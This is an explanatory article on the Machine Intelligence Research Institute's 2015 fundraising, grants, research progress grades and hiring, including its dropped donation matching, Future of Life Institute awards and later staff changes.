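# MIRI's finances, hiring and fundraising in 2015

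## What was MIRI in 2015, and what does its review of the year cover?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California, that works on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in January 2013, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In 2015 MIRI changed executive directors, expanded its full-time research team from three to six and raised $1.58 million. It published its own account of the year, a long blog post by Malo Bourgon (2016) titled *2015 in review*, on 29 July 2016.

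For its first twelve years, the institute mainly tried to interest people in its subject. It ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012 and supported the discussion site Less Wrong. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) announced a move away from movement-building, and in 2013 MIRI turned to mathematical research.

In December 2014, MIRI announced a written programme for that research, which it later named the agent foundations agenda. The agenda lists mathematical problems about how a system that reasons and decides reliably should work, whatever its eventual design. Nate Soares, who wrote the overview paper with fellow MIRI researcher Benya Fallenstein, liked to illustrate the gap in knowledge with the problem of programming a machine to reliably make as much diamond as possible. Soares would not have known how to do this even with unlimited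 computing power.

MIRI counted three full-time researchers at the start of 2015: Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Soares. It spent $947,787 in 2014, according to the tax return figures in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) put that year's contributions at $1,237,557. Contributions are donations and grants, and exclude book sales and investment income. MIRI's total revenue for 2014 was lower than its contributions, at $1,127,845, because the tax return also records a loss of $129,329 on the sale of assets.

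MIRI had also just switched to accrual accounting, which records income when a donor promises it or MIRI earns it, regardless of when the cash arrives. Comparisons with the years before 2014 are therefore rough.

### Why MIRI prepared to grow

Recruiting researchers was already one of MIRI's top goals for 2014, and it hired two research fellows (its title for full-time, permanent researchers) that April. Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director, still judged that the research programme had grown less than planned, mostly because MIRI lacked the staff to run new recruitment efforts. In January 2015, MIRI changed its estimate of how much money its field was about to attract.

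Two events led to the new estimate. In mid-2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of machines that far exceed human abilities, and well-known people in technology began to cite it. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new organisation concerned with risks from powerful technologies, brought leading AI academics and company researchers to a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Soares went expecting to spend the time answering objections, but recalled in MIRI's *An Astounding Year* that the attendees quickly agreed that serious problems lay ahead. The meeting produced an open letter, accompanied by a document on research priorities that drew heavily on MIRI's work, and Elon Musk gave $10 million for research grants.

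Shortly after the conference, MIRI concluded that funding for its field would improve and decided to start "gearing up for growth" (*Grants and fundraisers*, 2015). This was somewhat risky, since MIRI did not announce its own FLI grant until 1 July. Bourgon gives a slightly different chronology, in which MIRI planned to grow after seeing interest rise in 2014, then found in 2015 that it could afford to speed up those plans. The two accounts are compatible, and both suggest that the conference accelerated an existing plan.

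The bet was easier to make because MIRI had money in hand. At the end of 2013, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb had given it a large donation in the cryptocurrency XRP. MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) valued the gift at $525,000 on the day it arrived. By late March 2014 MIRI had sold about a quarter of the XRP for roughly $227,000, so the gift looked likely to yield at least its original value. MIRI also received payments from Singularity University, a separate organisation that had bought the Singularity Summit conference in December 2012. Those payments ended around the middle of 2015.

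MIRI also had a competitive motive for growing. Well-funded new groups were entering the field, and MIRI told its donors that it had to grow fast to stay at the forefront and help set the research agenda. MIRI's *Targets 1 and 2* (2015) called the moment a "critical juncture". Fundraisers naturally stress urgency, but MIRI had acted on this belief months before it asked for the money. It arranged six summer workshops and a three-week summer fellows programme, the latter with the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that had grown out of MIRI. It used both the workshops and the programme to find people worth hiring.

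### The change of executive director

During these preparations, Muehlhauser, who had led MIRI since late 2011, decided to leave. In *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director*, Muehlhauser (2015) announced on 6 May that he was taking a research post at GiveWell, which evaluates charities. MIRI later named his new employer as the Open Philanthropy Project, which GiveWell had created with the foundation Good Ventures. He had been reluctant to give up research for management, and he left on good terms, promising to keep advising MIRI and donating to it. The board unanimously backed Soares as his successor.

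Soares took over as director on 1 June 2015, having worked at Google, first attended a MIRI workshop in December 2013 and joined the staff in April 2014. In *Introductions*, Soares (2015) counted a dozen papers written since that April and named growing the research team as a top priority. Patrick LaVictoire had joined as the fourth researcher in March 2015, but Soares's move to management initially set back that growth by reducing the team to three again.

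On 11 June Soares spent three hours answering questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to give and work where they will do the most good. Asked about plans for taking MIRI "to the next level", Soares said MIRI planned to build a larger research team and have more contact with mainstream academia. Soares also wanted to experiment with how the team worked, since MIRI had freedoms that a university department lacks. After that, MIRI would decide whether to expand the first team faster or start a second one with a different approach to the problem.

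MIRI planned to add researchers first, then write and publish more. Three researchers were running workshops, assessing candidates, going to conferences, doing research, writing it up and trying to publish it, and Soares thought that nothing else would improve until there were more of them. He told readers to expect about as many papers in 2015 as in 2014, with the increase starting in 2016.

According to Soares, MIRI was short of talent more than money in June 2015. But if it hired a handful of people by December, he said, its runway "would start looking pretty short" and money would again be the constraint.

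Runway is how long an organisation's money would last at its planned rate of spending. At the end of 2014 MIRI had net assets (what it owned minus what it owed) of $2,186,119, equal to more than two years of spending at the 2014 rate. Yet in July 2015 it estimated that with a research team of five it would have about one year of runway. Most of the gap probably reflects MIRI's plans to spend more, though part of it may arise because net assets can include money that a charity is not free to spend. MIRI aimed to maintain twelve months of runway.

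### The 2015 review

Muehlhauser had written the reviews of 2013 and 2014 as executive director. Bourgon, who had recently become chief operating officer and second-in-command, wrote the 2015 review with substantial help from Rob Bensinger. The review of 2014 had appeared in March 2015, but this one was late, appearing seven months after the year ended, so Bourgon could report how several plans had fared in the first half of 2016.

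The longest part of the review covers research and lists publications for each problem area. The review then covers activities that supported research, such as hiring and workshops, followed by outreach and office matters, and then fundraising. The last part reports progress on five operational goals that MIRI had set in July and August 2015, starting with the goal of a core research team of about ten. Bourgon left wider strategy to a later post by Soares. The review breaks down income in some detail but includes almost no breakdown of spending, for which Bourgon referred readers to an independent accountant's report due in late August or early September 2016.

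MIRI's review of 2015 does not include a plan against which to judge the year. Muehlhauser had published a strategic plan in mid-2014 and in March 2015 promised another within a couple of months, but MIRI did not release one. Instead, its summer fundraiser post (MIRI 2015) listed five funding targets, from $250,000 to $6 million, and described what MIRI would do if it reached each one. The lowest would pay for one to three more researchers without shortening MIRI's runway. At $500,000, MIRI would expand to about ten core researchers and take on side projects. At $6 million, it would split into several teams working on the problem from different angles. Donations passed the second target but fell well short of the third.

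MIRI had previously set a single goal, which was to raise $1.7 million in the year from March 2014. It called this a stretch, and fell far short after deciding to put its effort into recruiting. Conditional plans are harder to fail, because an organization that raises less follows a smaller plan. But once the money arrives, the organization is committed to the plan it funds, and from the end of the summer of 2015 MIRI was committed to the $500,000 plan.

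### How MIRI graded its research

Bourgon compares the progress MIRI had expected in each research area with the progress it made. The grades run from "limited" through "modest" to "sizable".

| Area | The problem, roughly | Expected | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | How a system should assign probabilities to claims it has no time to prove, and learn about a world of which it is itself a part | Modest | Sizable |
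| Decision theory | How it should choose, including how it should reason about what would happen if it acted otherwise | Modest | Modest |
| Vingean reflection | How it can trust the reasoning of a successor more capable than itself | Modest | Modest |
| Error tolerance | How people can correct it after building it with flaws | Modest | Limited |
| Value specification | How people can give it the goals they intend | Limited | Limited |

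The one result above expectations rests mainly on an analysis in which MIRI's researchers split the problem of logical uncertainty in two. One part is to respect known logical relations. If a computation cannot output both 3 and 7, the probabilities of those two outputs should add up to no more than 1, even before anyone runs it. The other part is to learn from patterns, so that a reasoner who has seen enough digits of π comes to expect 3s and 8s equally often without a proof. The team found an algorithm for each part, but the two seemed incompatible. By July 2016 MIRI had made further progress on combining them, which MIRI's *New paper* (2016) described as a "major breakthrough" that it would soon announce. That makes the high grade more believable, though some of the work behind the grade dates from the first weeks of 2016.

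A second result in the same area was the reflective oracle, a theoretical device that lets agents reason without paradox about other agents as powerful as themselves. Jan Leike and two MIRI researchers used it to solve a long-standing problem in game theory.

The areas that went as expected also produced definite results. In decision theory, Andrew Critch proved that programs with limited resources can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma without being open to exploitation, if they can read each other's source code. In Vingean reflection, Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar produced a machine-checked proof that one reasoning system can, under certain conditions, trust another that reasons the same way. Bourgon adds that MIRI's staff disagreed about what more a practical solution would need.

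Progress on error tolerance was disappointing. The main problem there is corrigibility, the design of a system that lets its operators correct it, and MIRI did little more than fix minor defects in its existing understanding. Bourgon suggests that the problem may be harder than MIRI had thought, or that it may have to wait for better theories of logical uncertainty. Corrigibility was also a mid-level priority in 2015 and value specification a low one, so a grade of "limited" partly reflects how much effort MIRI chose to spend. Two days before the review appeared, MIRI announced a second agenda, on the alignment of machine learning systems, which was to take about half of its research time and give error tolerance and value specification more attention.

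MIRI set these grades itself. Bourgon does not define the three words, and MIRI's review of 2014, published in March 2015, contains no expected grade for any of the areas. Soares had listed progress on the core technical problems among MIRI's measures of success in June 2015, but he called it "a very fuzzy metric", so he also counted papers, conferences and collaborators. To Bourgon's credit, the list includes a miss. An external review of the research programme was still under way in July 2016, and Bourgon expected results within a few months.

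## How did MIRI raise $1.58 million in 2015?

MIRI received $1,584,109 in contributions in 2015, by Bourgon's count. About $960,000 came from two public fundraisers, one in the summer and one in December. Another $166,943 came from FLI grants, and the remaining $457,000 or so arrived at other times of the year. Funders earmarked $80,480 of the total for AI Impacts, Katja Grace's project on how AI is likely to develop and what effects it may have.

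### Why MIRI stopped matching donations

For several years MIRI had run a matching fundraiser each summer. Large donors promised to give in proportion to what others gave, so a gift of $100 might seem to bring in $200. On 1 July 2015 MIRI announced it would drop the match, even though matching had worked well, because most of its large donors were happy to give regardless of what smaller donors gave. MIRI also thought a match drew attention to the dealings between large and small donors and away from what it could do with the money. It mentioned doubts about matching from GiveWell and Ben Kuhn, who writes about effective altruism.

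GiveWell's main objection to donation matching was that most of it is dishonest. Its December 2011 post *Why you shouldn’t let “donation matching” affect your giving* describes donors who were planning six-figure gifts to the charities GiveWell recommended and would almost certainly have let GiveWell present those gifts as a match. GiveWell chose not to ask them, because small donors would have believed their donations were being doubled when the large gifts were coming anyway. It called this "illusory matching" and guessed that it was the norm.

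GiveWell accepted that some matching offers are real. A funder may pay part of a project's cost only if others cover the rest, though GiveWell thought this was rare. A funder may also withhold money purely to influence where other people give. A small gift then does bring in extra money, but GiveWell still advised donors to ignore the offer, because responding to it could draw them away from a better charity and encourage more funders to attach conditions.

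Most of MIRI's past matches were probably illusory, judging by its own description of its large donors. There was at least one exception. Guy Srinivasan commented under GiveWell's post that he had pledged money towards a match for the Singularity Institute on the condition that "any leftover goes to partying". GiveWell replied that this sounded like extortion.

Kuhn looked at whether matching works, and reviewed seven field experiments. His conclusion was that a match raises donations by something like 20%, with high uncertainty, whereas people who ran matches often seemed to assume that it doubled them. Kuhn gave the most weight to two of the experiments, and they found different effects:

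- In one, researchers wrote to 50,000 past donors to a liberal political nonprofit. People who received a matching offer were 22% more likely to give, but their gifts were no larger. Offering three dollars for every dollar given had no clear advantage over offering one.
- In the other, researchers sent 15,000 letters for a Lutheran charity in Minnesota. The match made no difference to how many people gave, but it raised the average gift by 42%.

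Kuhn recommended that large donors look into other ways of using their money to attract gifts, such as announcing it as seed money or using it to cover a charity's overheads.

These experiments are weak evidence about MIRI, which relied on a few hundred donors, many of whom followed its work closely. Kuhn noted that most of the studies tested impersonal mailings and might not apply to appeals that spread by word of mouth. GiveWell's argument applied more directly, because MIRI knew that its large donors would give anyway. Soares (2015) wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that donors who would normally have provided matching funds were giving to the fundraiser itself, so MIRI risked little by dropping the match. GiveWell later announced that it would run more matching campaigns, though it remained sceptical of the usual claims about them.

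### The summer fundraiser

In place of a match, MIRI offered donors its five funding targets.

| Target | MIRI's name for it | What the money would buy |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | Continued growth | All current work and one to three more researchers, with a twelve-month runway |
| $500,000 | Accelerated growth | A core team of about ten, plus side projects such as hiring one or two specialists in type theory, a field between mathematics and computer science |
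| $1.5 million | Taking MIRI to the next level | A "research steward" to recruit top mathematicians from around the world, and more competitive job offers |
| $3 million | Bolstering our fundamentals | Specialised conferences, programming tournaments, better equipment, experiments in how to run a research team, and the start of a longer runway |
| $6 million | A new MIRI | Further research teams with very different approaches to the problem |

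Judging by its past fundraising, MIRI could realistically reach only the first two targets. It introduced the $500,000 target by asking how fast it could grow if it had its largest fundraiser ever. The third target, $1.5 million, was more than MIRI had received in all of 2014. The three higher targets therefore served mostly to describe MIRI's ambitions, and perhaps to encourage very rich readers to donate.

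The drive ran for about six weeks and ended on 31 August. During it, MIRI published a series of posts explaining its research, its record and why it wanted money now. Donations passed the first target with four weeks to go and the second with about a week left. On the last morning the total was $543,373, according to MIRI's *Final fundraiser day* (2015). The post also introduced newly hired researchers and asked for last gifts.

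MIRI's *Our summer fundraising drive is complete!* (2015) reports a total of $631,957 from 263 donors, so nearly $90,000 came in at the very end. In its next newsletter, MIRI (2015) gave slightly lower figures of $629,123 from 258 donors, and said that the $129,123 above the second target would go towards the plans for the third. A year later, Bourgon put the total at $632,011.

The average gift was about $2,400. In the comments under MIRI's announcement on Less Wrong, one donor reported giving $10 and another $25,000, to which an employer would add $6,000. MIRI (2015) reported that the total beat its previous record by more than $200,000. Much of the increase came from mid-sized donors, as many more people gave between $5,000 and $50,000 than in MIRI's past fundraisers.

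Bourgon considered the new format a success. MIRI broke its record without a match, but it is hard to tell whether the targets helped. The total was 86% above MIRI's average summer fundraiser of the previous five years, which was about $340,000. But the fundraiser took place the year after *Superintelligence* came out and only months after Musk's gift, when MIRI's subject was getting far more attention than before. An effect of the size Kuhn estimated, in either direction, would be impossible to distinguish from the effect of that attention.

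Donors seem to have paid attention to the targets. One commenter on Less Wrong gave $540 to help MIRI reach "the type-theory goal", and a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum liked how the targets clarified what a donation would do. Another donor, who had already given about $15,000, revived matching on a small scale by offering to match the next five gifts of exactly $1,001. This donor was unlikely to give the money soon otherwise, and hoped this would satisfy the sceptics. Other donors took up all five matches.

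### The winter fundraiser

MIRI ran its second drive through December 2015, again with several targets and no match of its own. By then it was planning to spend about $1.8 million a year, and it had roughly twelve months of runway. The four targets were:

- **$150,000:** MIRI would keep its runway steady in early 2016 and continue all its current work.
- **$450,000:** MIRI would maintain its rate of growth.
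- **$1 million:** MIRI would recruit substantially more and take on new research projects.
- **$6 million:** MIRI would branch out into other approaches to its research problem, as in the summer's highest target.

The main purpose of the $450,000 target was financial security. MIRI wrote that if it raised that much, it would be "much more confident" that its growth plans were sustainable. It could also give more attention to academic outreach and spend less staff time on fundraising in 2016, and it might skip the next summer's drive.

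MIRI's *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016) reported $351,298 from 175 donors, about $99,000 below the target. Bourgon later gave a figure of $328,148, which is about $122,000 below the target. He warned that his numbers might differ from earlier ones because MIRI often makes small corrections to its donation records, but he gave no specific reason for this $23,150 drop. His total for the summer fundraiser was only $54 higher than the earlier figure.

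In his review, Bourgon says only that the winter drive "went well", without mentioning its targets. His description is defensible, since the drive raised more than twice its first target and beat MIRI's five-year winter average of about $250,000 by 31% on the lower figure and 41% on the higher one. It also came only three months after a record summer, so some regular donors may already have given what they could that year.

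Even so, the review does not mention that MIRI had named a sum that would make its growth secure and had failed to raise it. MIRI was more candid in January 2016, when it described closing the gap between its new budget and its yearly revenue as its "next big push". In September it opened another fundraiser, with a "basic" target of $750,000.

### The grants from the Future of Life Institute

FLI's competition was the first formal call for research proposals in AI safety. FLI offered about $6 million from Musk's gift in a first round, for projects of up to three years beginning on 1 September (Future of Life Institute, 2015). Outside experts were to review the proposals. Nearly 300 applicants responded.

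GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that FLI had to pay out Musk's money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. Most applicants asked for equal yearly sums, so funding a project that lasted only one or two years would leave part of the later money unused. The Open Philanthropy Project thought $6 million was too little for the number of good proposals, so it added $1,186,000. This paid for more projects and made it easier to include short ones. FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) puts the awards at $7.1 million, shared among 37 teams.

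MIRI had a part in four of these awards.

| Lead researcher | Amount | Purpose | Who handled the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benya Fallenstein, MIRI | $250,000 over three years | Workshops and research on the agent foundations agenda | MIRI |
| Katja Grace, AI Impacts | $49,310 | Research on the implications of advanced AI | MIRI, for AI Impacts |
| Ramana Kumar, Cambridge | $36,750 | Self-reference in HOL, a program for checking proofs, with Fallenstein | MIRI, for Kumar |
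| Owain Evans, Oxford | $227,212 | Algorithms that learn what people prefer even when they act irrationally, with MIRI's Jessica Taylor | Oxford |

Only four of the competition's 37 awards were larger than MIRI's main grant. One of them was $1.5 million for a research centre under Bostrom. The grant was also a form of recognition, since an expert panel had picked MIRI from a field that included many university researchers.

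The field was small, and MIRI had personal ties to one of the funders. GiveWell disclosed that Muehlhauser now worked for it and that Soares shared a house with two of its research analysts. Representatives of the Open Philanthropy Project attended the panel's final meeting and focused on the proposals that its contribution would affect. GiveWell thought the panel had judged consistently on quality and had not unduly favoured mainstream academics or the existing AI safety field.

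Bourgon reports that MIRI received $166,943 from FLI in 2015 and expected about $80,000 in each of the next two years. He does not break down the first sum, but it appears to combine a third of the main grant ($83,333) with the whole of the two small grants ($49,310 and $36,750). These add up to $169,393, which is within $2,500 of what MIRI received. Subtracting the two small grants from $166,943 leaves $80,883, close to the yearly payment that Bourgon expected.

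MIRI therefore probably received the first of three yearly instalments of its own grant, and the small grants in full. This inference fits the Future of Life Institute's description of most of its 2015 payments as first instalments of longer projects. AI Impacts also had little reason to receive its money in stages, since Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, expected the $49,310 to cover one year of work, up to September 2016.

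On this reading, about half of the FLI money that MIRI recorded in 2015 was for its own research programme. It is less clear how much MIRI received from FLI after that. *Top Contributors*, MIRI's list of lifetime donations, shows $250,252 from FLI, although the three grants that MIRI administered add up to $336,060. The listed amount may include little more than the main grant of $250,000. Alternatively, MIRI may have recorded only one more instalment after 2015, since the $166,943 recorded that year plus a third of the main grant is almost exactly $250,252.

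### Donors gained and lost

The largest single contribution Bourgon mentions is $219,000 from an anonymous funder who had not given before. He describes it as a one-time gift.

At least another $137,023 came through Raising for Effective Giving (REG), which raises money for charity among poker players, and the related Effective Altruism Foundation. Bourgon thought REG's real contribution was closer to $200,000, because some donors gave directly to MIRI on REG's advice. During the winter drive, MIRI (2015) announced that a poker player known as Ferruell would match gifts made through REG's website for two days. Ferruell had already been matching gifts from Russian poker players, up to an unstated limit in the tens of thousands of dollars.

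The technology investor Peter Thiel, a long-standing supporter, also stopped giving to MIRI in 2015. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists $1,627,000 in total from the Thiel Foundation, the largest sum on its list of past supporters. Bourgon does not explain why Thiel stopped giving. He attributes that year's fall in contributions from returning donors to Thiel's departure and to McCaleb's earlier gifts, which had included another $104,822 in 2014.

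The two fundraisers, the FLI grants, the anonymous gift and the money through REG add up to about $1,483,000, which is $101,000 less than the year's total, but this sum may count some gifts twice. The fundraiser totals include everything MIRI counted towards a drive, whoever gave it, while the other figures show what particular funders gave over the whole year. A gift made through REG in December could appear in both, and the anonymous gift may also have arrived during one of the drives. If there is any overlap, more than $101,000 came from donors whom Bourgon does not single out.

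The comparison with 2014 does not have this problem. Contributions rose by 28%, or about $347,000. The anonymous gift and the FLI grants together came to about $386,000, which is more than the increase. Without them, contributions would have fallen by about 3%. This slightly understates MIRI's fundraising in 2015, because the 2014 total included the last of McCaleb's large gifts. With that gift also excluded, contributions grew by about 6%, even though MIRI had lost Thiel as a donor.

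Growth also varied by donor size. Donors Bourgon classes as "large" provided 31% of contributions in 2015, up from 26% the year before, so their giving rose by roughly half. Small donors gave slightly less than in 2014, and fewer people gave for the first time. Bourgon attributes this to SV Gives, a fundraising event that had brought MIRI an unusual number of small gifts in 2014. Both the total number of donors and the number who returned were higher than in 2013.

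## Whom did MIRI hire, and did it grow as planned?

MIRI hired four research fellows in 2015 and one existing researcher moved into management, so its full-time research team grew from three people to six.

| Month | Change | Researchers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| January | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares make up the team | 3 |
| March | Patrick LaVictoire joins | 4 |
| June | Soares becomes executive director | 3 |
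| August | Jessica Taylor joins | 4 |
| September | Andrew Critch joins | 5 |
| December | Scott Garrabrant joins | 6 |

On the last day of its summer fundraiser, MIRI (2015) introduced the newcomers to its donors. LaVictoire had a mathematics PhD from the University of California, Berkeley, and had worked on applied machine learning and data science at Quixey, a search start-up. Taylor had recently completed a computer science master's at Stanford, with a focus on machine learning and on programming languages for probabilistic models. Critch, also a Berkeley mathematician, had worked as an algorithmic stock trader and co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality. Soares praised Critch's ability to explain complex ideas and expected Critch's enthusiasm to help interest the AI community in MIRI's research. Garrabrant was completing a mathematics PhD at the University of California, Los Angeles.

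Gifts and grants from earlier years paid for part of this growth. Before it opened the summer fundraiser in July, MIRI had used this money to arrange for Taylor to start in August and another fellow to start on 1 September. The other fellow was presumably Critch, who started on that day. Garrabrant is the only one of the four hires who clearly went beyond what MIRI could afford before the fundraiser.

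MIRI had expected to end the year with seven researchers. Mihály Bárász, a former Google engineer with a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, was due to join in the autumn but postponed until 2016. In July 2016 Bourgon wrote only that Bárász had "plans to join at a future date", and in October MIRI still expected him to join. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) and *2018 in review* (2019) together name eight new research staff, but not Bárász.

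### How MIRI found people

MIRI's six summer workshops introduced its research agenda to outsiders, and the three-week Summer Fellows programme taught mathematicians and AI researchers some of the skills the work requires. Bourgon says these events led directly to job offers for Garrabrant and Bárász.

At the first workshop of 2015, Garrabrant proposed a conjecture about the lengths of proofs and how a system should reason about choices it does not make. Sam Eisenstat, who did not yet work at MIRI, showed that both the original and a revised version were false. Garrabrant later impressed MIRI at the Summer Fellows programme and joined in December. MIRI hired Eisenstat in 2017.

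MIRI already knew Bárász, who had attended its earliest workshops and been lead author of a paper on cooperation between programs. Taylor had been working with MIRI in spare hours for months, and Critch had helped found an organisation that grew out of MIRI. So the summer's events brought in at most one full-time researcher that year whom MIRI did not already know well. They may have led to later hires. Nick Tarleton, who took part in the first Summer Fellows programme, joined as an engineer in 2017.

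A change to the research associates programme turned out to be a better source of staff. Research associates had mostly been unpaid collaborators, some of them only loosely involved. After the summer fundraiser MIRI began paying them, and in return they spent a significant amount of time on its projects while remaining at other institutions. Bourgon names seven associates who made significant contributions: Stuart Armstrong, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Abram Demski, Vanessa Kosoy, Ramana Kumar, Kaj Sotala and, before becoming a fellow, Garrabrant. Garrabrant eventually joined full-time, and Demski and Benson-Tilsen followed in 2017. Paying people part-time was a cheap way for a small institute with unusual research problems to see how they worked before offering them a permanent post.

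MIRI also took on research interns. Kaya Stechly and Rafael Cosman wrote up and consolidated old results, and Jack Gallagher programmed tools in type theory. Bourgon counts three interns in one part of the review and two in another, but three is more likely given the three names. An office manager also joined as MIRI moved to larger offices.

Much of MIRI's contact with possible recruits took place online or off-site. MIRI opened the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a public site for technical work, where its researchers and collaborators started 139 discussions in 2015. Garrabrant regularly posted results there before he was hired. MIRI also sponsored 36 meetings of local research groups under the name MIRIx, and helped organise a decision theory conference in Cambridge and a ten-week seminar at Berkeley.

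### The goal of ten researchers

MIRI's first operational goal was to have a core team of roughly ten researchers. Its other four were to hire one or two type theorists, start a programme for visiting scholars, get an independent review of its research, and publish a few papers in leading venues.

MIRI had tied its plan for a team of ten to a $500,000 funding target. It passed the target but had set no date for reaching ten, so it had not missed a deadline by ending 2015 with six researchers. It described ten as about the most it could manage "in the near term" without a much larger recruiting effort. Bourgon was pleased with the year's growth and said MIRI had held back on hiring in the first half of 2016 to help the newcomers settle in.

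Between December 2015 and March 2017, the research team grew by only one person. In September 2016 MIRI hired Ryan Carey as an assistant research fellow, a junior post lasting one or two years, to work with Taylor on the machine learning agenda. Late that year MIRI described itself as still "fairly funding-constrained" and told donors that their gifts over the winter would strongly affect its hiring plans for 2017 and 2018. In March 2017, MIRI (2017) counted seven research fellows and assistant fellows, evidently the six researchers of December 2015 plus Carey, and expected to reach ten in three to four months.

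On 31 March MIRI announced that it had hired Eisenstat and Marcello Herreshoff, both from Google. They were its first new research fellows since 2015, and Herreshoff was another old acquaintance, having attended MIRI's first research workshop. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported these two arrivals and those of Demski and Benson-Tilsen, but also the departures of LaVictoire and Taylor. These changes took the team from seven to nine, one short of the goal at the time when MIRI had expected to meet it. The team may have had ten members for a few weeks, depending on when LaVictoire and Taylor left.

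MIRI passed ten people by the end of 2017, counting everyone on its research staff. In its December appeal, MIRI (2017) announced its first software engineers, Tarleton and Jesse Liptrap, and planned to hire around ten more people over two years, roughly doubling its research staff. Two years later, MIRI (2019) reported that it had eight more research staff and that a ninth would bring the total to 20, which implies about eleven at the end of 2017.

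Counting by name also gives eleven, the nine from July plus two engineers. But this count includes Carey, whose post was temporary, and Critch, who took leave to help launch two other organisations. One was the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley. MIRI's *March 2018 Newsletter* (2018) announced that Critch had become the Center's first research scientist. MIRI hired the two engineers for a new and more experimental line of work, whereas in 2015 it had wanted ten people mainly to put more time into basic research on its existing problems. By that standard it had eight or nine at the end of 2017, and arguably never reached the goal before replacing it with a larger one.

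Of the four fellows hired in 2015, only Garrabrant was still at MIRI by the spring of 2018. MIRI's *Our Team* page still listed Garrabrant in 2024, along with Yudkowsky and Fallenstein. The departures did the most harm to the machine learning agenda, which Taylor had led. MIRI reported that the researchers on that agenda had moved on to other projects on good terms. It had also come to find the agenda less obviously tractable than its other work, and reduced its focus on it.

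Money limited MIRI's hiring, and its requirements for researchers probably did too. MIRI later explained that it used to need people whose "research taste", their sense of which questions and approaches were worth pursuing, closely matched its own. The next steps in its new projects were clearer, so good engineers and mathematicians could contribute without such a close match. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) describes an early stage of this change, when MIRI was looking for engineers to test safety ideas in code and planning fewer events like the workshops of 2015. The research staff grew by about five over 2016 and 2017 and by eight over the next two years. MIRI also had much more money in the later period, so the looser requirements were not the only reason for the faster growth.

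### Type theorists, visiting scholars and papers

MIRI wanted type theorists to study programs that reason about similar programs. Doing this in practice requires a programming language whose programs can read and check other programs written in it, and existing proof-checking tools could not fully do this. MIRI hoped one or two specialists would build what was missing. It thought the results might also help people who write highly secure operating systems.

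MIRI advertised for a type theorist but never reported hiring one. In July 2016 Bourgon expected to make the hire after the next few core researchers, and in March 2017 MIRI postponed it for at least another six months. Gallagher continued the work as an intern, and MIRI held a workshop on type theory in April 2016. Its closest hire was Edward Kmett, a well-known developer of the programming language Haskell, who joined in 2018. Kmett's main interest was making programming languages both efficient and highly reliable, which was related to the project donors had helped fund in 2015 but distinct from it.

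For its visiting scholars programme, MIRI had proposed to pay professors' summer salaries while they worked at its offices on shared interests, and to bring in a few graduate students or postdoctoral researchers. In 2016 it instead ran a colloquium series with the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. More than fifty researchers came for short stays, and the series included eighteen talks and three weekend workshops. Stuart Russell and Bart Selman, two prominent AI professors who had become advisers to MIRI in 2015, helped plan the series and spoke at it.

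This probably introduced MIRI to more academics than the original plan would have, but a few days of talks cannot replace a summer of joint research. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley awarded MIRI $75,000 for a closer collaboration, a project on corrigibility with Russell and a new postdoctoral researcher, but MIRI could not fill the post in time and the project never started. Russell later received a large grant to found the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Critch joined.

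Progress on publications was better, though Bourgon rated it only "moderate (but not great)". The machine-checked proof by Fallenstein and Kumar appeared at a conference on theorem proving in August 2015, and the work on reflective oracles appeared at a conference on logic. The best venue was the 2016 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, which accepted two papers by MIRI researchers and associates. Both had first authors from outside MIRI: Jan Leike, for a paper that used reflective oracles to solve a problem in game theory, and Laurent Orseau of the AI company DeepMind, for a paper on systems that people can safely interrupt.

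MIRI soon lost enthusiasm for this goal. In October 2016, Soares listed the time spent drafting papers and proposals among the institute's main mistakes of the year, and MIRI planned to write fewer papers in 2017. From early 2017, it also kept a growing share of its results private.

### Open Philanthropy's assessment

MIRI had said it was looking for ways to get public feedback from independent researchers. The Open Philanthropy Project, a possible funder where Muehlhauser now worked, reviewed MIRI and published its assessment in September 2016 to explain a grant. The judgments in it were mainly those of Nick Beckstead, Daniel Dewey and Holden Karnofsky.

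Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results of the previous eighteen months. It wanted the selection to favour newer staff, so that it could judge whether additional researchers would contribute much. The assessment was therefore also an early test of MIRI's hiring in 2015. MIRI submitted five pieces of work:

- Fallenstein and Kumar's proof about systems that trust one another's reasoning
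- An unpublished draft by Kosoy on estimating answers that are too costly to compute
- Two papers on logical uncertainty with Garrabrant as first author, one of them written with Soares and Taylor
- An unpublished result called logical induction, a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them

Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and two of them reviewed each of the first four pieces in detail. It also commissioned outside reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda and why it might matter for safety. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed logical induction, after hearing it presented, because MIRI had not yet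 written it up and had asked for confidentiality.

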